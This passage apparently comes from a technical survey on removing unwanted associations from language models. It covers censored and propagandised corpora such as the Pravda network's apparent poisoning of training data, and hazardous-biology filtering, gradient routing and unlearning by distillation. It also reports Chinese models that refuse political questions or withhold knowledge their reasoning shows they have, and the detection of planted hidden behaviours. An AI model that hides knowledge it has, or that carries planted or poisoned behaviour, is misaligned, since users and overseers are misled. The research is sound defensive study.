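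The other difficulty is that reweighting can only use the texts the censor left. Suppose people write 1,000 texts expressing an official view and 1,000 expressing a dissenting one, and censorship keeps all of the official texts but only 10 of the dissenting ones. The correct weights, 1/k(x), are 1 for an official text and 100 for a dissenting one. These weights restore the balance, because each view then has a weighted total of 1,000.

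The drawback is that half of the total weight now depends on ten texts. A standard way to measure this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 2,000² / (1,000 × 1² + 10 × 100²) = 4,000,000 / 101,000 ≈ 40.

The 1,010 surviving texts have an effective sample size of only about 40. If one of the ten dissenting texts happens to be about fishing rights, so will a tenth of all dissent in the corrected corpus.

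Smaller weights increase precision but leave the corpus less balanced. With a weight of 10, the effective sample size rises to 605, but dissenting texts make up only 9% of the weighted corpus, compared with 1% without weighting.

For a language model, a weight of 100 means roughly that the model sees the same ten texts 100 times each, so it may memorise them word for word instead of learning the view they express. Developers usually avoid repeating text this much. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages, some of which have very little text. Its developers repeated text in those languages at most 2.5 times, citing evidence that the risk of memorisation grows after three or four repetitions. With a limit of 2.5, the dissenting texts in the example would rise from 1% of the corpus to 2.4%.

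The ten survivors may not be typical either. Censors are more likely to miss or tolerate mild criticism than a direct attack, so giving the survivors more weight would produce a lot of mild criticism. Other texts survive because their writers use code. Some Chinese internet users have referred to the crackdown of 4 June 1989 as "May 35th", which a free writer has little need to do. Such a text is therefore more likely in the sanitised collection than in the free one, and gets a weight below 1. This wording would be rare without censorship, but if the plain version is gone, the correction removes dissent instead of restoring it.

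Giving dissenting texts more weight doesn't help if none of them survive. Pan and Xu think this is a real problem for China, where decades of censorship have left some information, such as reports of collective action, largely absent from digital text.

A model trained on other languages as well as a censored Chinese corpus can learn material that a model trained on that corpus alone would lack. Waight and colleagues prompted models about China in Chinese and English, and used a language model to judge which answer was more favourable to China's government. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. These models had evidently also learned less favourable accounts, mainly from English text. The task for them is more to make this material available in Chinese than to restore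 it.

### Cutting Russian text by topic

Dropping a document is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this on a large scale with text shaped by the Russian state. They believe nobody had filtered training data for this purpose before.

They first excluded web addresses on lists that included outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get pro-Russian claims into the training data of language models. The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters based on words that tend to occur together and removed the clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

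They cut whole topics for a reason similar to the problem of the missing dissenting texts. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison, so the Russian text that remains online about the war is mostly one-sided. They relied on the other languages in the corpus, whose writers can express a range of views, instead of trying to restore a balance within Russian.

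This avoids estimating any weights, but it treats all documents on a topic alike. In the earlier example, it would remove both the 1,000 official texts and the ten dissenting ones. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance, for example from forum discussions. They also assume that what the model learns about the war in Polish or Finnish will influence what it writes in Russian. That is plausible, since Waight and colleagues found that slant spreads between languages. But the spread was strongest between languages with similar scripts, and most of the languages in this corpus don't use Cyrillic.

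Nobody knows whether the filtering worked. Bergmanis and colleagues didn't test the model for political bias, and training a second model on the unfiltered text would have cost too much. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. Training two much smaller models, one with the removed documents and one without, would be an affordable way to measure the filtering's effect.

The same tools also work in reverse, since replacing w(x) with 1/w(x) produces a filter that favours the censored view. *Position* (2026) argues that research on AI alignment is unintentionally equipping censors. It observes that lists of keywords and blocked sites are good at removing specific facts and events, while trained classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. It adds that anyone who alters public text can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

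### Learning what a biased model can't explain

The closest successful tests of using a small model of a bias to correct a larger model come from work on reading comprehension and similar tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. In some well-known datasets, the second sentence often contains "not" or "never" when the answer is "contradiction", so a model can do well by looking for negation and ignoring the first sentence.

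Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start by training a "bias-only" model, which sees only such superficial clues. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer y:

p(y) ∝ p_main(y) × p_bias(y).

The bias-only model stays fixed, and training adjusts the main model so that the product is right. Suppose that there are two possible answers and the main model starts by giving each of them 0.5. If the bias-only model gives the right answer 0.9, so does the product, and the error is only 0.1. If the bias-only model gives it 0.1, the error is 0.9, and the correction to the main model is nine times as strong. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where superficial clues suggest the wrong answer. After training, the researchers use the main model alone.

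On five datasets, this approach improved results on test questions where the clues no longer worked. The gains included 12 percentage points on questions about pictures and 9 points on questions designed to mislead. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) took much the same approach to sentence pairs and also improved performance on two difficult test sets.

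In both cases, the researchers had to know what the bias was. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) removed that requirement in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They trained the bias-only model briefly on a small random sample of the training data, because they expected a model to learn superficial clues before anything deeper. The method still improved performance on the difficult test sets, so a bias estimated from a small sample can help correct training on a much larger dataset.

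These results give the proposal some support, but its premises were much easier to meet in these experiments. The small sample came from the same dataset as the rest, so the bias had the same form in both. The dataset also contained examples that went against the bias, such as contradictions without a negation. Every example was labeled with a correct answer, so the main model could be trained to predict that answer instead of relying on the shortcut, but a corpus of newspapers has no such labels.

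A small model trained to predict the next word in censored newspapers learns grammar as well as slant. If it served as the bias-only model, training would put little pressure on the main model to learn grammar, and the main model would probably write badly on its own. One would have to use the ratio p_C/p_U instead, which cancels whatever the two small collections share but brings back all the difficulties of measuring a contrast.

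The method may also hide a bias instead of removing it. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained probes on the representations of models debiased this way. The more strongly the training pushed a model away from biased answers, the more easily the probes could extract the bias. One possible reason is that a model has to detect a misleading clue to avoid relying on it. Even the most successful methods related to the proposal therefore count as suppression rather than removal.

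### Refusals are not in the newspapers

A contrast between collections of text can only contain slant that a model would absorb from text in pretraining, so it misses any censorship that developers may add afterwards. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and providers of many AI services offered to the public must pass a security assessment before release.

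Pan and Xu tried to separate the two by asking four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% of the questions (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the other models refused at most 2.8%. If refusals came mainly from the training text, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The two groups were also much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain the gap between them.

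The comparison is good evidence that most refusals come from choices developers made, though Pan and Xu stress that it can't prove regulation was the cause. It reveals less about absorbed slant, which would affect the answers a model does give. Wrong answers are harder to interpret than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The model may have withheld information it had learned, or its training text may have contained too little about him.

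A reasoning model's written reasoning can help distinguish these cases. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored articles. It returned an error or an empty reply for 12 (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. This measure is rather crude, since the model could have copied those words from the question. In a more convincing test, Qiu and colleagues had a related DeepSeek model write an answer from R1's reasoning, then compared it with R1's own answer. R1's answers tended to omit references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. In those cases the material was available to the model, so a gap in the training text can't explain its absence.

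They detected no suppression on technology or the environment, although Chinese social media censor some incidents in those areas. The model's censorship therefore doesn't match the media's, so a contrast measured on media text would be a poor guide to what the model suppresses.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for added censorship inside two Chinese models. They trained a related public model, the reference, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Then they gave the suspect and reference models 518 groups of new prompts and measured where their activations still differed. A large difference suggests that the suspect model processes those prompts in a special way.

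For Qwen2.5-7B, prompts about politically sensitive subjects in China stood out by 4.3 or 5.0 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers measured the difference. For DeepSeek-7B, the figures were only 1.8 and 0.9. In models with planted hidden behaviours, the prompts that triggered them stood out by between 5 and 205 standard deviations. A comparison of Llama 2 before and after its later training showed no such jump on the Chinese subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the difference is specific to the Chinese models' training after pretraining, but that the method can't show whether anyone intended it. The method would also miss any slant that both the suspect and reference models absorbed in pretraining, because subtracting one from the other would cancel it out.

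Subtracting a contrast between newspapers would leave a chatbot's refusals largely as they were, because newspapers don't contain them. A model can also refuse less often and still avoid certain words. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) gives six selected examples in which models were asked neutrally to describe images connected with Tiananmen, Tibet or Xinjiang. They responded with euphemisms, changes of subject or open endorsement of the official position. The examples don't show how common such responses are, but a test that only counted refusals would have passed most of them.

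## Keeping an association out during training

Bergmanis and colleagues removed whole topics from their Russian training text but could not afford to train a second model on the full text to measure the effect. Researchers working on medicine, toxicity and dangerous biology have trained such pairs of models. They have tried leaving out the unwanted text, confining what a model learns from it to weights that a developer can delete, and training a new model on the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning.

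### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never reads about hazardous biology is harder to misuse. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
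2. A small classifier scores the remaining documents, and the program discards those above a threshold.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist caught, over 8% of the total. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering had no visible effect on general knowledge or common sense. They measured hazardous knowledge with four-option exam questions, but always choosing the longest option would have scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, models rated each answer without seeing the others, and those trained on filtered text did no better than chance.

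Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. It trains the model until its activations on the forget set are at right angles to the original ones. But when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as those with safeguards added after training. This test measures how much training is needed to teach the subject again. A second test, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, is better evidence about what the weights contained. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if their weights contained no hazardous knowledge to recover.

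Resisting 10,000 training steps gives little protection against a determined attacker, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting enough specialised text would be harder.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each of which an expert could answer from memory and anyone else could answer by reading a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together.

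They also tried adding false biology to the training text, using hazardous documents that another model had rewritten. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have made the models more familiar with the subject without giving them any coherent false belief. Slocum and colleagues succeeded with a different design, in which thousands of documents supported the same claim.

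### Deleting words instead of documents

If an article on greenhouse farming contains a few sentences about *E. coli*, a document-level filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried loss masking, which leaves the unwanted tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them, and removal, which also replaces each of those tokens with a placeholder in the input.

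Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. To label tokens, they used features inside Gemma 2 9B that respond to medical text. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these labels, and its predictions differed from them on about 11% of tokens.

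Rathi and Radford measured success by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train it with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology.

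The factor of 7,000 measures what the model failed to learn, not how hard it is to teach the model later. To bring the largest model up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, fine-tuning needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, three times as much after loss masking, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. With loss masking, the model evidently learned something useful from reading the medical words, even though it was never trained to predict them.

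A developer may also want a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. This would also explain why probes on the filtered models distinguished poorly between neurology and infectious disease.

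Filtering is sensitive to labelling errors. It became much less effective when Rathi and Radford flipped a small share of the labels at random. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it discards more harmless text.

### Giving unwanted knowledge its own weights

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a method that tolerates missing labels. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing reserves a small group of weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a text labelled as virology, for example, a mask sets the updates to the other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change. The developer deletes them after training.

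Labelling will miss some virology texts, and a model trained with only the labelled ones filtered out will learn from the rest in the normal way. With routing, the reserved weights can absorb much of what the model would learn from these unlabelled texts. Suppose that a model's prediction on a virology text is a + b, where a comes from the ordinary weights and b from the reserved ones, and that the correct value is 1. If training on labelled texts has already raised b to 0.9 and a starts at 0, the error on an unlabelled text is at most 0.1, so the ordinary weights have little left to learn. In a filtered model, which has no b, the error would be 1.

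Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. When all of them had labels, filtering was the most robust method. A rival method, which sent labelled stories through one network and all other stories through another, failed unless every forest story had a label. This supports the explanation above, because the network for labelled stories could not absorb anything from the unlabelled ones.

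In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of a model's activations, and "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became closely aligned with that coordinate. This absorption helps when the labels cover only part of a subject, but the reserved weights may also absorb things the developer wants to keep.

The early method damaged the model considerably. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the reserved weights raised the prediction error (the average of −log p) by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. They then repaired the model with a little training on web pages and retrained it on two hazardous examples. The error remained 0.18 higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on web pages, so the method had a small selective effect.

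Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this damage with selective gradient masking, which treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the reserved ones | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row gives the model practice at working without the weights that it will later lose.

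To test the method on missing labels, they trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They defined leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million), and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from any Spanish the filter misses.

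Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared the method with RMU and two filters, and measured how many biology tokens it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Dropping biology articles | 85 million |
| Dropping medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 million |
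| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was no more durable than the stricter filter and only slightly more durable than the milder one. It was more precise, however, because the masked model predicted biology worse than either filtered model but kept more of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered one. Masking needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. One training run also produces two models, since a developer can keep a copy with the reserved weights for trusted users. The main limitation is that these models are very small, and the tests measured only how well they predicted text. Shilov and colleagues also expect the models to use information supplied in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did.

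### Same outputs, different starting weights

Filtering and routing have to begin before training. For a model that already exists, distillation may keep most of its abilities and leave out the unwanted ones. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher.

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle model on the English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random starting weights, to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on both languages. Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened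 in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the skills to remove and addition and subtraction as the skills to keep.

The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The bilingual model had retained some of its Korean even though its outputs no longer showed it. Any unlearning method that trains only on outputs could likewise leave behind some of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

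A developer normally has no oracle to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues tried using unlearned models. They applied a standard unlearning method to the bilingual model, then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialized student. The student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as an oracle. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining text, and distillation could use unlabelled text.

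How well distillation works depends on the teacher. In arithmetic, RMU left a teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and distilling it worked less well than distilling a teacher with 80% and 1.3%. A teacher's outputs can also contain hidden information. If unlearning only moved the right answers to the bottom of the teacher's ranking of possible answers, as it did in Hu and colleagues' work on postcodes, a student might copy that ranking.

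Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN.

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new model, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the old weight, and in the experiments β mattered much less than α. Setting both to 1 gives a fully random student. Distillation then repairs the model. A larger α makes the model more resistant to relearning, but the repair takes longer. Keeping part of the old weights may also allow subliminal learning, which depends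 on the teacher and student sharing a starting point.

At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. This range somewhat understates the computation UNDO needs, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. Running a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computation per step, which would bring the range to about 80% to 107%. The comparison also assumes that the original model already exists. A developer who hasn't trained one yet could filter the data and train only once.

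Lee and colleagues had less success with a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, but the model's MMLU exam score fell by about 4.9 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

### What filters throw away

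Every filter also discards harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter from O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged for removal were hazardous.

Filters for offensive text can also remove text about the groups they are meant to protect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence about how warts are examined. The researchers chose the sample to include many cases where automated systems disagreed, so the percentage is not an error rate for the web as a whole.

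The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The slur list instead flagged fewer of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%). All these rates come from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how much of all text about each group a developer would lose. But they do show that a filter's errors can affect some groups more than others. The remaining training text might contain fewer insults about a group, but also less about its ordinary life.

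### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to subtract

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that filtering out toxic text can make toxicity harder to remove later. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

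Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement near 1, subtracting it also removes much of something else. If the value is 0, the subtraction leaves the other directions alone. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare kind of sequence became less entangled as its share of the training data increased.

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. To reduce toxicity, they shifted the activations of 30 attention heads along a toxicity direction while the model ran. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The perplexities are calculated from the prediction errors they report.

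| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

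The fairest comparison is between steering settings that do similar damage to the model, as measured by perplexity. With weak steering, the model trained on some 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model on both tests, at almost the same perplexity. At a perplexity of about 17 or 18, it was less than half as toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. So the evidence that the 4chan text helps is good for weak steering and mixed for stronger steering. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

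The extra 4chan text also helped a method that changes the weights, training on pairs of better and worse replies. After this training, the clean model had a ToxiGen toxicity score of 38.9, and the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text scored 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning benefited much less, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6.

Steering only suppresses toxicity. With steering off, the model trained on 4chan data is more toxic than the one trained without it. The approach makes most sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers.

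### Which associations suit which method

| Method | Cost | Durability | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | A full training run, plus under 1% for the filter | Over 10 times that of later safeguards | 6.9 billion weights |
| Token removal | A full training run, plus a token classifier | 13 times that of RMU | 1.8 billion |
| Selective gradient masking | A full training run, plus 5–6% | 7 times that of RMU | 254 million |
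| UNDO | 60–80% of the steps of a new training run | Close to an oracle's in small models | 2 billion, with weaker results |
| Toxic data and steering | A full training run, plus an edit whenever the model runs | Lasts only while the steering is on | About 1 billion |

The durability figures come from different subjects and tests, so they are not a ranking.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits knowledge but not tendencies. Knowledge of how to modify a virus has to be precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap that is hard to fill. Being rude or complying with harmful requests takes no special knowledge. They tested models whose training data another team had filtered for harmful text, and found them not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered models. This explanation would reconcile their results with those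 of Li and colleagues, but it remains a conjecture because no experiment has applied the same filter and the same tests to both kinds of association.

Filtering is a good choice for private data, such as home addresses, that the developer can identify before training. If a deletion request arrives after training, filtering would require a new training run, so unlearning followed by distillation may be more practical. Routing is most useful for a subject that is hard to label completely, if the developer accepts losing some related knowledge.

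Document filtering is poorly suited to removing the link between "nurse" and "she", because the link is spread across ordinary text that a model needs for other reasons. Swapping pronouns, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, at least keeps the rest of each document. Token removal could hide the pronouns near occupations, but nobody appears to have tried it. If the aim is to make the model's decisions fair rather than to keep it from learning the stereotype, it may be better to let it learn the concept clearly and then edit its activations, as Karvonen and Marks did.

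The slant of a censored press combines specific claims, a general tone and missing information. Filtering could remove scripted articles that researchers can match to a known source. Routing might also catch some of the rewritten versions that matching misses, though nobody has tested this on propaganda. Neither method can supply what the censor removed. *Position* notes that a model can't produce information missing from its pretraining text unless someone adds it through later training or in the prompt. A gap left by a censor's filter may be as hard to fill by fine-tuning as the gap in O'Brien and colleagues' models. But those models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included the right abstract, so a model trained on censored text could probably use an uncensored article in its prompt.
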